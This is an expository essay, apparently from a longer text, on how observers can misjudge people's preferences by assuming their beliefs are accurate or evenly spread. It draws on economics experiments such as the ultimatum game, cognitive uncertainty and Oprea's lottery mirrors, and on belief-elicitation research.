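These results assume that the doctor and the observer both know the true relationship between patients' files and their illnesses. Even the doctor who ignores the heart trace correctly judges what blood pressure and heart rate imply. Laidlaw and Russell acknowledge that observers rarely know the true probabilities, and suggest estimating them from data. But better data about patients cannot correct for a doctor's false beliefs. A doctor who thinks every risk is twice its true size, and treats when it seems to reach 20%, makes the same decisions as an accurate doctor who treats at 10%.

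This matters because Laidlaw and Russell propose checking for unfair treatment by estimating c separately for different groups, such as patients with and without insurance. Suppose a doctor applies a 10% threshold to everyone but underestimates uninsured patients' risk by half. The doctor will treat them only when their true risk reaches 20%. An observer who assumes the doctor's beliefs are accurate will infer a ratio of nine for insured patients and four for uninsured ones, and may conclude that the doctor cares less about missing heart attacks in people without insurance. The uninsured patients do get worse care, but correcting the doctor's risk estimates would fix it.

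Observers can sometimes detect false beliefs. *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data* (Rambachan, 2024) shows when a researcher can identify systematic prediction mistakes in medical diagnosis, hiring and pretrial release, and derives a statistical test for them. In the simple threshold model, a doctor who regularly treats patients with a 5% risk and sends home patients with a 30% risk cannot have both accurate beliefs and a single threshold. The doctor who doubles every risk would pass this check, because the decisions are still consistent with one threshold.

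Other later work reduces the number of decisions needed. In *Cooperative Inverse Decision Theory for Uncertain Preferences* (2023), Robertson, Zhang and Koyejo have an expert and a machine work together, and the machine learns the expert's trade-off by choosing which cases to ask about. They report an exponential improvement over earlier methods. Choosing cases helps because the machine can ask about a patient with a 50% risk, then one with 25% or 75% depending on the answer, and keep halving the range where c could lie. If the doctor answers consistently, five answers locate c to within 0.02, compared with 185 decisions in the earlier example. The machine still needs to know what risk the doctor sees in each case.

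### Assuming accurate beliefs or asking for them

Economists use the term rational expectations for the assumption that people have accurate beliefs, meaning that they know the objective probabilities of what they face, given their information. In *Measuring Expectations*, Manski (2004) argues that this assumption is often extremely implausible, and that researchers should ask people for their probabilities instead.

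One of Manski's examples is the ultimatum game, in which a proposer offers to share money with a responder. If the responder accepts, they divide the money as proposed, and if the responder refuses, neither gets anything. Proposers often offer half, and experimental economists have taken this as evidence that people value fairness. Manski calculates the best offers for proposers with one of two sets of preferences and one of three sets of beliefs. With $10 to divide, these offers are as follows.

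| Proposer's belief about the chance of acceptance | Offer if the proposer wants only money | Offer if the proposer cares equally about both payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Rises from 50% for $0 to 100% for $5 | $2.50 | $5 |
| Rises from 0% for $0 to 100% for $5 | $5 | $5 |
| Rises from 0% for $0 to 100% for $10 | $5 | $6.67 |

Four of the six proposers offer an even split, and two of those four want only money. An observer who sees only a $5 offer therefore can't tell whether the proposer values fairness. The observer also needs to know what the proposer expected.

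The researcher could use the true acceptance rates if proposers knew them, but Manski asks how they could. People who try to learn probabilities face the same obstacles as the economists who study them. Labour economists disagree about how much schooling raises earnings, partly because nobody can observe what graduates would have earned without it. Manski thinks it implausible that teenagers have worked out the answer. Even if their beliefs are accurate given their information, the researcher must know what information they have. In earlier work, Manski showed that if young people ignore their own ability when predicting their earnings, a researcher who assumes they consider it may wrongly conclude that they don't care about earnings.

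Economists long refused to ask people about their expectations because they considered actions more trustworthy than words. Manski looked for the evidence behind this view and found little. Since the early 1990s several large surveys have asked for numerical probabilities, and respondents have been as willing to give them as to answer ordinary questions about attitudes. They use the whole scale from 0 to 100, usually rounding to the nearest 5. Numbers are also easier to compare than phrases such as "fairly likely", which people interpret differently.

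### An experiment in which beliefs changed the answer

In *Measuring Inequity Aversion in a Heterogeneous Population Using Experimental Decisions*, Bellemare, Kröger and van Soest (2008) estimated preferences in the ultimatum game using both kinds of belief. Participants came from a representative internet panel in the Netherlands. Each of 377 proposers divided 1,000 points, worth €10, by choosing one of eight offers. The offers closest to an even split were 450 and 550 points. The 335 responders said which of the eight offers they would accept. After choosing, the proposers estimated how many people out of 100 would accept each offer, or how many would reject it.

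The table compares the responders' decisions with the proposers' beliefs, as estimated by Bellemare and colleagues after allowing for the wording of the question.

| Points offered | Proposers who made this offer | Responders who would accept | Typical belief about acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | 5% | 11% |
| 150 | 0.5% | 15% | 31% |
| 300 | 4% | 32% | 42% |
| 450 | 39% | 93% | 54% |
| 550 | 53% | 92% | 59% |
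| 700 | 1% | 68% | 49% |
| 850 | 0% | 58% | 44% |
| 1,000 | 1% | 55% | 34% |

Proposers greatly underestimated how many people would accept a nearly even split. They did correctly expect that some people would reject very generous offers.

Bellemare and colleagues then fitted a softmax model in which people value their own points but dislike having less or more than the other player. They fitted it once with the proposers' reported beliefs, corrected for wording, and once with the true acceptance rates. In a supplement, they give the average estimates of these dislikes for small payoff gaps, in utility lost per point of difference.

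| | Using reported beliefs | Assuming accurate beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Proposers' dislike of having more | 1.31 | 3.12 |
| Proposers' dislike of having less | 0.30 | 0.64 |
| Responders' dislike of having more | 1.74 | 1.90 |
| Responders' dislike of having less | 1.59 | 1.83 |

Assuming accurate beliefs more than doubled both estimates for proposers. It made much less difference for responders, who know the consequences of accepting or refusing.

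The proposers' expected earnings may explain why. With the true acceptance rates, offering 450 points earns the proposer 513 points on average, and offering 550 earns 412. More than half of proposers chose 550, so if they knew these rates, they gave up about 100 points to avoid earning more than the responder. With the beliefs in the table, the two offers would earn about 299 and 265 points, so proposers would have expected to give up only about 34. A much weaker dislike of having more is enough to explain that choice.

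The two versions of the model fitted the overall pattern of ultimatum offers about equally well, although the one that assumed accurate beliefs did worse for proposers under 35. Bellemare and colleagues therefore used each version to predict the choices of a separate group of 260 people in a dictator game, in which the other player must accept whatever the proposer offers. Beliefs about acceptance don't matter in this game, so it tests the estimated preferences more directly.

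| Dictator's offer | Actual share | Predicted using reported beliefs | Predicted assuming accurate beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 7% | 7% | 67% |
| 450 points | 51% | 44% | 2% |

This is strong evidence that the reported beliefs led to better estimates of what proposers wanted. But the reports needed correction, because proposers implied lower acceptance rates when asked about acceptance than when asked about rejection. Bellemare and colleagues assumed that the two wordings biased the answers by equal amounts in opposite directions, which they could not confirm from their data.

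### When people do not act on the beliefs they state

An observer who uses stated beliefs assumes that they resemble the beliefs behind the choice. Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker (2008), in *Stated Beliefs and Play in Normal-Form Games*, found reason to doubt this. Their participants played 14 two-person games with three actions for each player, and stated how likely they thought their opponent was to choose each action. Participants chose the action with the highest expected payoff under their own stated beliefs just over half the time, compared with about a third of the time if they had chosen at random. Their stated beliefs also reflected deeper strategic thinking than their actions did.

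The rate is higher in some other experiments. Rey-Biel (2009), in *Equilibrium play and best response to (stated) beliefs in normal form games*, found that 67.2% of actions were best responses in simpler games with three actions. Wolff and Folli (2024), in *Why Is Belief-Action Consistency so Low?*, list a study with a rate of 89%, but its games had only two actions, so random choice would have given a rate of 50%.

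These tests also assume that players care only about their own expected money, because they usually count an action as a best response only if it maximises that amount. A player who dislikes risk or cares about the opponent's earnings may choose a different action while still acting on the beliefs they stated. Such a mismatch would be evidence about the player's preferences and no reason to distrust the stated beliefs.

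Wolff and Folli's own experiment largely rules out that explanation. In each of 24 rounds, 55 participants chose one of four boxes and could win €7 if they avoided the box that a randomly selected participant in an earlier experiment had chosen. Since the only possible outcomes were €7 and nothing, anyone who wanted the money should have picked the box they thought the other person was least likely to have chosen. When a single box was best given their stated beliefs, participants picked it 68.4% of the time.

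Wolff and Folli suggest that people who are unsure of a probability do not have one number in mind. Someone considering a bet on a football match may put their team's chance at 60%, then remember that a top scorer is injured and put it at 33%. In Wolff and Folli's model, a person draws a new estimate from a range of possible ones each time they need it, so the estimate behind a choice can differ from the one they report. With two options, if a fraction e of a person's estimates favours the wrong option, the choice matches the report with probability

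e² + (1 − e)²

because the estimates behind them must be either both right or both wrong. If e is 0.2, they match 68% of the time, even though the person always acts on the estimate they have in mind.

To test the model, Wolff and Folli showed participants between 0 and 360 of the earlier choices before each round. More information should make people more certain if it fits what they already thought, and often less certain if it doesn't. When the sample and the participant's stated belief pointed to the same box, the best-response rate rose from about 74% with very little information to about 81% with 360 choices. When they pointed to different boxes, it fell from about 62% to 47%. Sorting the rounds by reported belief is imperfect, since errors in the reports alone could produce a similar pattern. But in another experiment, participants reported their beliefs twice, seven seconds apart with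 no new information, and often gave different answers.

If this explanation is right, an observer should treat a stated probability as a noisy measurement, as Bellemare and colleagues did by including a reporting error in their model. Noisy reports may still be better than the alternatives. Bellemare and colleagues note that Nyarko and Schotter found in 2002 that players' actions were more often best responses to their stated beliefs than to beliefs researchers inferred from past play.

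Asking people for their beliefs may also change what they choose. Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker found that stating beliefs had mostly insignificant effects on later actions, and Bellemare and colleagues avoided this risk by asking after people had chosen. Hua (2025), in *Belief Elicitation as Behavioral Design*, registered an experiment to test whether stating what other people do affects what participants then do in a similar situation.

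People may also hold a belief without using it. *Understanding Belief Behavior Correspondence* (2025), a psychology paper, argues that the association between beliefs and behaviour is often small and variable. It proposes that a belief affects behaviour only if the person infers an action from it, and that this inference may be more likely when they have a goal to act than when they are gathering information. Someone may sincerely say there is a 60% chance of rain and still leave without an umbrella, because they never connected the forecast with what to take. An observer who assumed that the person had used the 60% when choosing would wrongly infer that they hardly mind getting wet.

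## What goes wrong when possibilities are treated as equally likely

An observer who knows nothing about a person's beliefs may treat the possibilities as equally likely, but this can mean three different things. The person may really have uniform credence, as most people do about a fair coin. The observer may assign the person uniform credence by default. Or the observer may think the person has some definite credence, and spread probability evenly over the credences they might have.

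If the person thinks the chances are even, the observer should say so and use that figure. Mistakes arise when the even chances are the observer's assumption rather than the person's belief.

### Assuming that the person sees even chances

The person in the earlier example carries an umbrella when the forecast gives a 30% chance of rain and leaves it at home when the chance is 10%. If they believe the forecasts, the ratio w/k of their dislike of getting wet to their dislike of carrying the umbrella is between 3.33 and 10.

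Suppose an observer has not seen the forecasts and assumes that the person gives rain a 50% chance every day. On the day they carry the umbrella, 0.5·w must be at least k, so w/k is at least 2. On the day they leave it, 0.5·w must be at most k, so w/k is at most 2. Only a ratio of 2 fits both days, and it would make the person indifferent between carrying the umbrella and leaving it. This estimate looks more precise than the true range but lies outside it.

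The error carries over into predictions. If this observer later learns that the person thinks rain is 40% likely, a ratio of 2 implies that the person will leave the umbrella at home, since 0.4 · 2 is less than 1. Anyone with a ratio of 3.33 or more would take it. The observer could keep assuming 50% and still fit every choice by letting the utilities change with the weather and the forecast, but those utilities would no longer describe a stable preference.

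Softmax choice makes the problem harder to notice, because the observer can treat the changes from day to day as noise and estimate w from how often the person carries the umbrella. Suppose that k and the reliability parameter α are both 1. In a wet month, the forecast is 30% on four days out of five, so the person carries the umbrella on 80% of days. An observer who assumes a constant credence of 50% needs a w of about 4.8 to explain that. In a dry month, the forecast is 30% on only one day in five, and the person carries the umbrella on 20% of days. The observer now needs a w of about −0.8 and concludes that the person enjoys getting wet, although only the forecasts have changed.

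### Averaging beliefs and mixing over them

Suppose the observer knows that w/k is 5 and wants to predict whether the person will take an umbrella. Someone with a credence of 50% will always take it, because 0.5 · 5 is well above 1.

But perhaps the observer knows the person saw one of two forecasts, one giving a 90% chance of rain and the other 5%, but has no idea which one the person saw. The person will take the umbrella if they saw the first forecast and leave it if they saw the second, so the observer should expect to see the umbrella half the time. If the observer instead averages the two credences, the result is 47.5%, which isn't the person's credence in either case, and the observer will wrongly predict that the person is certain to take the umbrella.

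To mix over beliefs, the observer works out what the person would do under each possible credence, and then weights those predictions:

P(choice | utilities) = P(choice | utilities, p₁) · P(p₁) + P(choice | utilities, p₂) · P(p₂) + …

This differs from averaging the credences first because choice is not linear in credence. In this example, the choice switches at a credence of 20%. Softmax choice smooths the switch and reduces the difference but doesn't eliminate it. With k and α both equal to 1, the averaged credence gives a probability of 0.80 that the person carries the umbrella. Mixing gives 0.65, halfway between 0.97 for the gloomy forecast and 0.32 for the cheerful one.

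The difference also matters when the observer infers preferences from a choice. Suppose that w/k is unknown and the person leaves the umbrella at home. An observer who averages the credences concludes that w/k is below about 2.1. An observer who mixes over them concludes that w/k is below about 1.1 if the person saw the gloomy forecast, and below 20 if they saw the cheerful one. For the second observer, a ratio of 5 is still possible, and if there are other reasons to think the person minds rain, the choice suggests that the person saw the cheerful forecast. The averaging observer cannot learn anything about the person's beliefs from the choice, because averaging has already fixed them at a single credence.

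An observer who doesn't know which forecasts were available might treat every credence from 0 to 1 as equally likely. A person with ratio r carries the umbrella when their credence is at least 1/r, so the observer gives this a probability of 1 − 1/r. Suppose the observer sees them carry it one day and leave it the next, and treats their credences on the two days as independent. The probability of this pair of choices is then (1 − 1/r) · (1/r).

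| w/k | Probability of carrying it one day and leaving it the next |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25 |
| 3.33 | 0.21 |
| 5 | 0.16 |
| 10 | 0.09 |

A ratio of 2 fits best, as before. But the other ratios fit nearly as well, so this observer knows that the two choices provide very little information. If the forecasts later become available, the estimate can move into the correct range, which the observer who insisted on 50% had already ruled out.

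### How the list of states changes the answer

The usual argument for equal probabilities is the principle of indifference, or principle of insufficient reason. *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities* gives its simplest form, which assigns a probability of 1/K to each of K mutually exclusive events when nothing is known about how likely they are.

The rule's answer depends on how the observer lists the possible events. With the states "rain" and "no rain", rain gets 1/2. If the observer splits rain into drizzle and downpour, there are three states and rain gets 2/3. Suppose the person minds drizzle as much as a downpour. The observer who saw them carry an umbrella one day and leave it the next will now infer a ratio of 1.5 instead of 2 from the same behaviour. If the observer instead keeps rain as one state and splits dry weather into sunny and cloudy, rain gets 1/3 and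 the inferred ratio is 3. With four kinds of dry weather, the ratio would be 5, which happens to fall in the correct range.

A die's six faces are physically alike, which is a good reason to list them as the possibilities and treat them as equally likely. Most of the states that matter to people's choices, such as the weather, have no such symmetry.

Observers who spread probability evenly over possible preferences face the same problem, because their conclusions depend on which quantity they use to describe those preferences. Suppose an observer knows only that w/k lies between 3.33 and 10. If every ratio in that range is equally likely, there is a 75% chance that it is above 5. But the observer could just as well describe the person by the lowest chance of rain at which they would take an umbrella, which is k/w and lies between 10% and 30%. If every threshold in that range is equally likely,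 the chance that w/k is above 5 is only 50%.

### Equal probabilities as a starting point

There is still a reasonable case for uniform priors. Bayes' rule requires the observer to start with some probabilities, and unequal ones need a justification that the observer may not have. With equal starting probabilities, the explanation that best predicts the evidence ends up the most probable. Further evidence can also quickly reduce the effect of a poor starting point. Suppose one observer thinks it equally likely that a walker has seen a gloomy forecast or a cheerful one, while another gives the gloomy forecast only a 20% chance. Both then learn that the walker has cancelled a picnic, which is four times as likely after a gloomy forecast. The first observer's probability for the gloomy forecast rises to 80% and the second's to 50%. After two more independent pieces of evidence of the same strength,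 the probabilities are 98% and 94%.

This defence covers an observer who spreads probability over what the person might believe, but not one who assigns the person a credence of 50%. The second observer has given no probability to any other credence, so evidence can't change the estimate.

The observer also needs evidence that distinguishes the possibilities, and choices alone often don't provide it. For example, a doctor who thinks every risk is twice as high as it is makes the same decisions as a doctor who judges risks accurately but worries more about missed cases. An observer who starts by giving these two explanations equal probability will still do so after watching a thousand decisions.

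Trying several priors is a sensible precaution. In the first umbrella table, where two ratios and two credences were equally likely at first, seeing a strict maximiser carry the umbrella raised the probability of the higher ratio to 67%. That figure would have been 83% if the observer had first thought the lower credence four times as likely as the higher one, and 56% if those odds were reversed. The higher ratio is more likely in all three cases, but a conclusion that needed more than 60% confidence would depend on the prior.

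### When people do lean towards equal probabilities

So far, the observer has assumed that the possibilities are equally likely. People sometimes lean towards this assumption too, in a way that depends on how the possibilities are listed for them.

Analysts often ask people for probabilities by listing events that together cover every possibility and asking how likely each one is. In five studies reported in *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis*, Fox and Clemen (2005) found that people's answers were biased towards giving every listed event the same probability. They call this partition dependence, because the answers depend on how the list divides up the possibilities. It affected judgements about both separate events and continuous quantities. People who knew more about the subject showed less of it, but even leading experts in decision analysis showed it too.

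Fox and Clemen suggest that people start from equal probabilities and then adjust too little for what they know. They considered other explanations, such as that listing an event makes it come to mind more easily, or that people take the list as a hint about what the questioner expects. They thought none of these could fully account for the results.

Fox and Rottenstreich showed in 2003 that a question's wording can suggest a list of possibilities without stating it. Asking whether Sunday will be hotter than any other day next week suggests two possibilities, that it will or it won't, and so a starting point of 1/2. Asking whether the hottest day next week will be Sunday suggests seven possibilities, one for each day, and a starting point of 1/7. People's answers shifted toward these starting points, although both questions ask for the same probability. Ding and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting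 partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*, repeated these studies with 603 Americans recruited online. They judged the replication mostly successful, though the effects were weaker than in the original and some parts did not replicate.

Letting people express their uncertainty doesn't remove the bias. Participants in *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities* gave a lower and an upper probability instead of a single number. Someone who knows nothing could avoid relying on the list of possibilities by giving a very wide range, but the participants' answers still depended on it.

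This complicates inferring people's preferences by asking for their beliefs. Suppose a walker who would put the chance of rain at 30% without a list of possibilities is indifferent about taking an umbrella, so that w/k is 3.33. Suppose also that any list pulls their answer a quarter of the way towards equal probabilities. Asked about rain and no rain, they will say 35%, and the observer will infer a ratio of about 2.9. Asked about drizzle, downpour and dry weather, they will give rain a total of 39%, and the observer will infer about 2.6.

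These estimates are wrong only if the list affects the walker's answer but not their choice. If the walker decided while looking at a weather app that lists drizzle, downpour and dry weather, they may have acted on the inflated probability. The observer would do best to ask about the states as the person saw them when choosing.

### Cognitive uncertainty

Enke and Graeber (2023), in *Cognitive Uncertainty*, proposed people's doubts about their own decisions as a broader reason why they might treat different probabilities too much alike. A gambler who knows that a lottery ticket has a 35% chance of winning may still be unsure how much the ticket is worth to them. Enke and Graeber call this doubt cognitive uncertainty, as distinct from not knowing whether the ticket will win.

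In their model, a person who finds a problem hard does not reach the best decision exactly. The average decision is a mixture:

average decision = λ · (best decision) + (1 − λ) · (default decision)

The best decision maximises the person's expected utility. The default is what they would do without thinking it through, and lies somewhere in the middle of the range. The weight λ is 1 for someone who works out the answer perfectly, and falls as their thinking becomes noisier.

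The formula has two readings. A person may always start from the default and adjust only part of the way, or may sometimes work out the answer and otherwise pick at random. Both readings give the same average answer, and Enke and Graeber do not try to choose between them.

Online experiments with more than 3,000 participants in total tested the idea. In one task, participants said what guaranteed payment they would value as much as a lottery ticket, which paid between $15 and $25 with a stated probability and otherwise nothing. In another, they saw coloured balls drawn from a hidden bag and estimated the probability that the bag was bag A. They also estimated the chance that an investment in the American stock market would be worth less than a given amount in a year.

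After each answer, Enke and Graeber asked participants how certain they were that it was close to the right one. For a lottery, "close" meant within 50 cents of its true value to them. A participant who was 80% certain had a cognitive uncertainty of 20%. Cognitive uncertainty was above zero for 83% of the lottery valuations, 93% of the estimates about bags and 97% of the stock market forecasts. Participants were fairly consistent in how uncertain they were, and those who reported more uncertainty also changed their answers more when they faced the same problem twice.

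The more uncertain people were, the less their answers changed with the probabilities. When the chance of winning rose by 10 percentage points, participants with no cognitive uncertainty raised their valuation by about 7% of the prize on average, while those with cognitive uncertainty of 50% raised it by about 4%. For a $20 prize, Enke and Graeber's estimates imply the following average valuations.

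| Chance of winning $20 | Average winnings | Valuation with no cognitive uncertainty | Valuation with 50% cognitive uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $2 | $5.40 | $7.20 |
| 90% | $18 | $17.10 | $13.60 |

Uncertain participants therefore valued the long shot more and the near-certainty less. They likewise overestimated the probability of unlikely events and underestimated that of likely ones when asked about bags and the stock market.

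These correlations could arise if some kinds of people are both less confident and less sensitive to probabilities. So Enke and Graeber also made the problems harder. Some participants valued a ticket that paid $20 with a probability of (7 × 6/2 − 11)%, which is 10%. Replacing numbers with sums raised cognitive uncertainty by 45% for lotteries and 48% for bags. In other experiments, the computer drew the chance of winning at random from a narrow range around the original figure, which leaves the overall chance unchanged. This raised cognitive uncertainty by 23% for lotteries, and a similar change raised it by 33% for bags. In every case the answers moved further towards the middle, which is good evidence that difficulty itself causes the effect.

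It is less clear that people fall back on equal probabilities. Enke and Graeber estimated the default at about 0.52 for beliefs about the two bags, but with two possibilities, one half is both the equal probability and the middle of the scale. To separate these explanations, they increased the number of states from two to ten, which should lower the default if it depends on that number. The results were mixed. For lotteries, the default was a valuation of roughly 40% of the prize, which is not a credence. Enke and Graeber say they have no general theory of where the default comes from.

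To an observer, noise can look like an attitude to risk. Someone who cares only about average winnings, and has a λ of 0.6 and a default of 40% of the prize, will on average value a 10% chance of $25 at $5.50, although it is worth $2.50 to them. They will value a 90% chance at $17.50 on average, although it is worth $22.50. An observer who takes these valuations at face value will wrongly conclude that this person seeks risk when the chance of winning is low and avoids it when the chance is high.

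The same thing can happen when someone decides whether to carry an umbrella. If their credences move 40% of the way from the forecast towards one half, a forecast of 30% becomes a credence of 38%, and 10% becomes 26%. If they carry the umbrella when the forecast is 30% and leave it at home when it is 10%, w/k is between 2.6 and 3.8. Taking the forecasts at face value would give a range of 3.33 to 10, and assuming a credence of 50% on both days would give 2. An observer who can find out how far the person's credences move, for example by asking about them, can avoid both errors.

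### Lotteries without risk

If apparent risk attitudes come from the difficulty of the problem, they should also appear in equally difficult problems without risk. Oprea (2024) tested this in *Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity* using such problems, which he calls deterministic mirrors.

Oprea described each lottery as a set of 100 boxes. In one lottery, 10 boxes contain $25 and 90 are empty. The computer opens one box at random and the participant receives what is inside, so this is a 10% chance of $25. The mirror uses the same boxes, but the computer opens all of them and pays the participant the total divided by 100, which is $2.50 for certain. Because the mirror involves no risk, a person's attitude to risk is irrelevant, and valuing it at anything other than $2.50 is a mistake.

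The experiment focused on two well-known patterns that inspired prospect theory, the leading psychological model of risky choice. In the first, the fourfold pattern, people tend to value a small chance of a gain at more than its average payoff, and a large chance at less. With losses, they tend to pay more than the average loss to avoid a small chance of losing money, but prefer to gamble when a loss is likely. In the second, loss aversion, people turn down an even chance of winning or losing unless the possible gain is considerably larger than the possible loss.

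Both patterns appeared in the mirrors. In the main experiment, with 184 participants, the fourfold pattern was 97% as strong for mirrors as for lotteries, and loss aversion was about 80% as strong. People who deviated more in lotteries also tended to deviate more in mirrors, with a correlation of 0.62. Only 14% of participants behaved as a pure theory of risk preferences would predict, showing the patterns in lotteries but not in mirrors. Using simpler arithmetic made little difference. Changing how participants were asked for valuations changed their answers about four times as much as removing the risk did.

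Oprea concluded that these patterns are largely mistakes people make when something is hard to value, and that they reveal little about people's tastes for risk. If so, an observer who infers a preference for long shots from lottery valuations is making an error like the ones above, mistaking the effects of difficulty for a preference.

### Did participants understand the boxes?

*Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity: Comment* (Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed the data and argued that the experiment had mainly confused people. Before giving valuations, participants answered four multiple-choice questions about how a lottery paid and four about how a mirror paid, retrying any they got wrong until they got it right. Three-quarters of participants made at least one error. Among those who made none, the median valuation of a mirror matched its true value, while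 that of a lottery followed prospect theory.

Simonsohn expanded on the argument on the research blog Data Colada. In Oprea's studies, 21% of participants gave incoherent answers, such as valuing a 10% chance of $25 above a 90% chance, compared with about 3% in earlier studies. Even among participants who had made no errors on the questions, the rate was 12.4%. *New Comment on Oprea (2024)*, which announces a separate test of Oprea's method, reports that 55% of participants valued 90 boxes of $25 below 10 boxes of $25. It attributes most of the anomalies in the mirrors to random choices by these participants.

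Random answers don't cancel out in these valuations. Values picked at random between $0 and $25 average $12.50, which is far too high for a 10% chance of $25 and far too low for a 90% chance, just as prospect theory predicts. If 80% of people value the mirror of the 10% lottery correctly at $2.50 and the other 20% answer at random, the mean valuation will be $4.50, although the median will still be $2.50. Random answers can also explain the correlation between lotteries and mirrors, because careful people will be close to the correct value in both and careless people will be far from it. Wu (2025) reports in *Comment on Oprea's latest AER paper* that a revised version of the comment also makes this argument about the correlation.

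Oprea (2025), in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, replied that the questions were meant to teach participants, and that participants' error rate dropped sharply as they worked through them. He also showed that the result for people who made no errors on the questions depends on using the median. This group's mean valuations of mirrors still differed from the true values in the direction prospect theory predicts. About three-quarters of all deviations were in that direction, both in this group and in the full sample. The group's errors in valuing mirrors and lotteries were also still correlated.

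That last figure is weaker evidence than it looks. If people choose a value between $0 and $25 at random, 90% of their answers for the 10% mirror will be too high, because there is more room above $2.50 than below it. For a 25% mirror, 75% will be too high. Across the chances Oprea used for gains, random answers would put about 82% of errors on the side prospect theory predicts. An imbalance of three to one is therefore not evidence of anything more systematic than guessing.

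But the criticism has limits. Guessing is also a kind of mistake, so if guessing produces the fourfold pattern in lotteries, the pattern still isn't a preference. Both sides agree that such errors can be mistaken for risk attitudes, but they disagree about how common the errors were in the earlier studies that supported prospect theory. The low rates of incoherent answers in those studies favour the critics. However, the complaint about confusion applies less to Enke and Graeber's results, because they excluded more than half of their prospective participants for failing comprehension or attention checks. The remaining participants still gave answers closer to the middle when the problems were harder.

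Oprea's student sample also points to a mixture of causes. These participants had more training and five times the usual stakes. Their fourfold pattern was weaker than in the main experiment for both lotteries and mirrors, as expected if carelessness or difficulty contributes to it. The mirrors also resembled the lotteries less than in the main experiment, with a fourfold pattern 82% as strong as in the lotteries and loss aversion 54% as strong. Real attitudes to risk could explain some of this difference, although risk might also make a hard problem harder.

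Simple choices would be a better test than valuations. If people choose between $2.50 for certain and a 10% chance of $25, random answers pull the share who gamble towards one half, so they cannot create a majority for gambling. The evidence from such choices conflicts. Oprea reports that Ferdinand Vieider found in 2023 that people made nearly identical choices about mirrors and lotteries. Data Colada describes a later experiment by George Wu in which the choices differed. Only half of Wu's participants took the 10% gamble, which guessing could explain. But fewer gambled when the gain was likely, and guessing would have produced the same share in both cases. There was no such difference with mirrors.

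## Reading hedged bets

A person can spread money over several possibilities at once, but must either carry an umbrella or leave it at home. Suppose a woman spends €30 on two kinds of ticket, each costing 50 cents. A rain ticket pays €1 if it rains on Saturday, and a dry ticket pays €1 if it doesn't. She buys 40 rain tickets and 20 dry ones, so she will receive €40 if it rains and €20 if it doesn't.

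She may want only money, even though some of her tickets are bound to be worthless. An observer might mistakenly think she is torn between two aims. If she knew it would rain, she would spend all €30 on rain tickets. She buys some dry ones because she doesn't know whether it will rain, and because going from €20 to nothing on a dry day would hurt her more than an extra €20 on a wet day would please her.

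### What the split reveals

Let x be the amount she receives if it rains, y the amount if it stays dry, and p her credence in rain. Write u′(x) for her marginal utility, which is how much one more euro would add to her utility when she already has x. The tickets cost the same, so at the best division she can't gain by swapping one kind for the other:

p · u′(x) = (1 − p) · u′(y)

Economists often assume constant relative risk aversion, which means that doubling what a person has always divides the value of an extra euro by the same factor, 2^γ. The number γ measures how strongly the person dislikes risk. With this assumption, u′(x) is x^(−γ), and the equation becomes

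x / y = [p / (1 − p)]^(1/γ)

So the ratio of the amounts is the odds of rain raised to the power 1/γ. The woman's ratio is 2, so her odds are 2^γ. If γ is 0.5, her credence in rain is 59%. If γ is 1, it is 67%, and if γ is 2, it is 80%. The more cautious she is, the more confident she must be to take such a lopsided position. An observer who knows that she dislikes risk but not how much can conclude only that she thinks rain is more likely than not.

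Changing the prices separates her credence from her risk aversion. If a rain ticket costs R times as much as a dry one, the best division is

x / y = [p / (R · (1 − p))]^(1/γ)

Suppose rain tickets now cost 67 cents and dry tickets 33 cents, so R is 2, and she again has €30. The three descriptions that fitted her first purchase predict different second purchases.

| γ | Credence in rain, from the first purchase | Receives if it rains, at the new prices | Receives if it stays dry, at the new prices |
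|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 59% | €22.50 | €45.00 |
| 1 | 67% | €30.00 | €30.00 |
| 2 | 80% | €33.25 | €23.50 |

The observer can also look for the prices at which she buys equal numbers of both tickets. Her marginal utility is then the same in both states, so R equals her odds whatever γ is. If she buys equal numbers when rain tickets cost twice as much as the other tickets, her credence in rain is two-thirds.

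This calculation assumes that a euro matters as much to her in rain as in sunshine. If it doesn't, the observer can still infer γ by varying the prices, but the inferred "odds" are her odds multiplied by the relative value of a euro in the two states.

The observer also needs to know what else depends on the weather. Suppose she sells ice cream and will earn €20 more on a dry Saturday than on a wet one. If the tickets are equally priced, her credence in rain is 50% and she is at all risk-averse, she does best to buy 40 rain tickets and 20 dry ones, the same purchase as before, because this leaves her equally well off in both states. She is insuring her business, but an observer who looked only at the tickets would wrongly conclude that she expected rain.

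### A test without a formula for utility

*Savage in the Market* (Echenique and Saito, 2015) derives a test that doesn't require a value for γ. The test shows whether a finite list of purchases is consistent with some single credence and some concave utility function, one where each extra euro adds no more utility than the one before.

For example, suppose a man buys tickets for Saturday's weather on two days, with no news about the weather in between.

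| | Budget | Price of a rain ticket | Price of a dry ticket | Rain tickets bought | Dry tickets bought |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | €30 | 60 cents | 40 cents | 40 | 15 |
| Tuesday | €60 | 40 cents | 60 cents | 45 | 70 |

On Monday he buys more rain tickets than dry tickets, although rain tickets cost one and a half times as much. With a concave utility function, that makes sense only if his credence in rain is at least 60%. On Tuesday he buys more dry tickets, although they are now the expensive ones. That requires a credence in rain of at most 40%, so no single credence explains his purchases on both days.

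The general test uses pairs of unequal payoffs. The observer chooses the pairs so that each state appears as often among the larger payoffs as among the smaller ones, and so does each purchase. For each pair, the observer divides the price of the ticket that gives the larger payoff by the price of the ticket that gives the smaller one, then multiplies the ratios together. The data pass if no such choice of pairs gives a product above 1. The man's pairs are 40 and 15 on Monday and 70 and 45 on Tuesday. The product is (60/40) · (60/40), or 2.25, so he fails.

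The rule follows from the fact that, in a best purchase, credence times marginal utility equals the price times a constant for that purchase. When the observer multiplies the ratios, the credences and constants cancel because the pairs are balanced. This leaves only marginal utilities, with those of the larger payoffs in the numerator. Since marginal utility never rises as payoffs grow, the product can't exceed 1. Echenique and Saito also prove the converse, that if the data pass, some credence and some concave utility function fit them. A computer can check the rule efficiently even for long lists of purchases.

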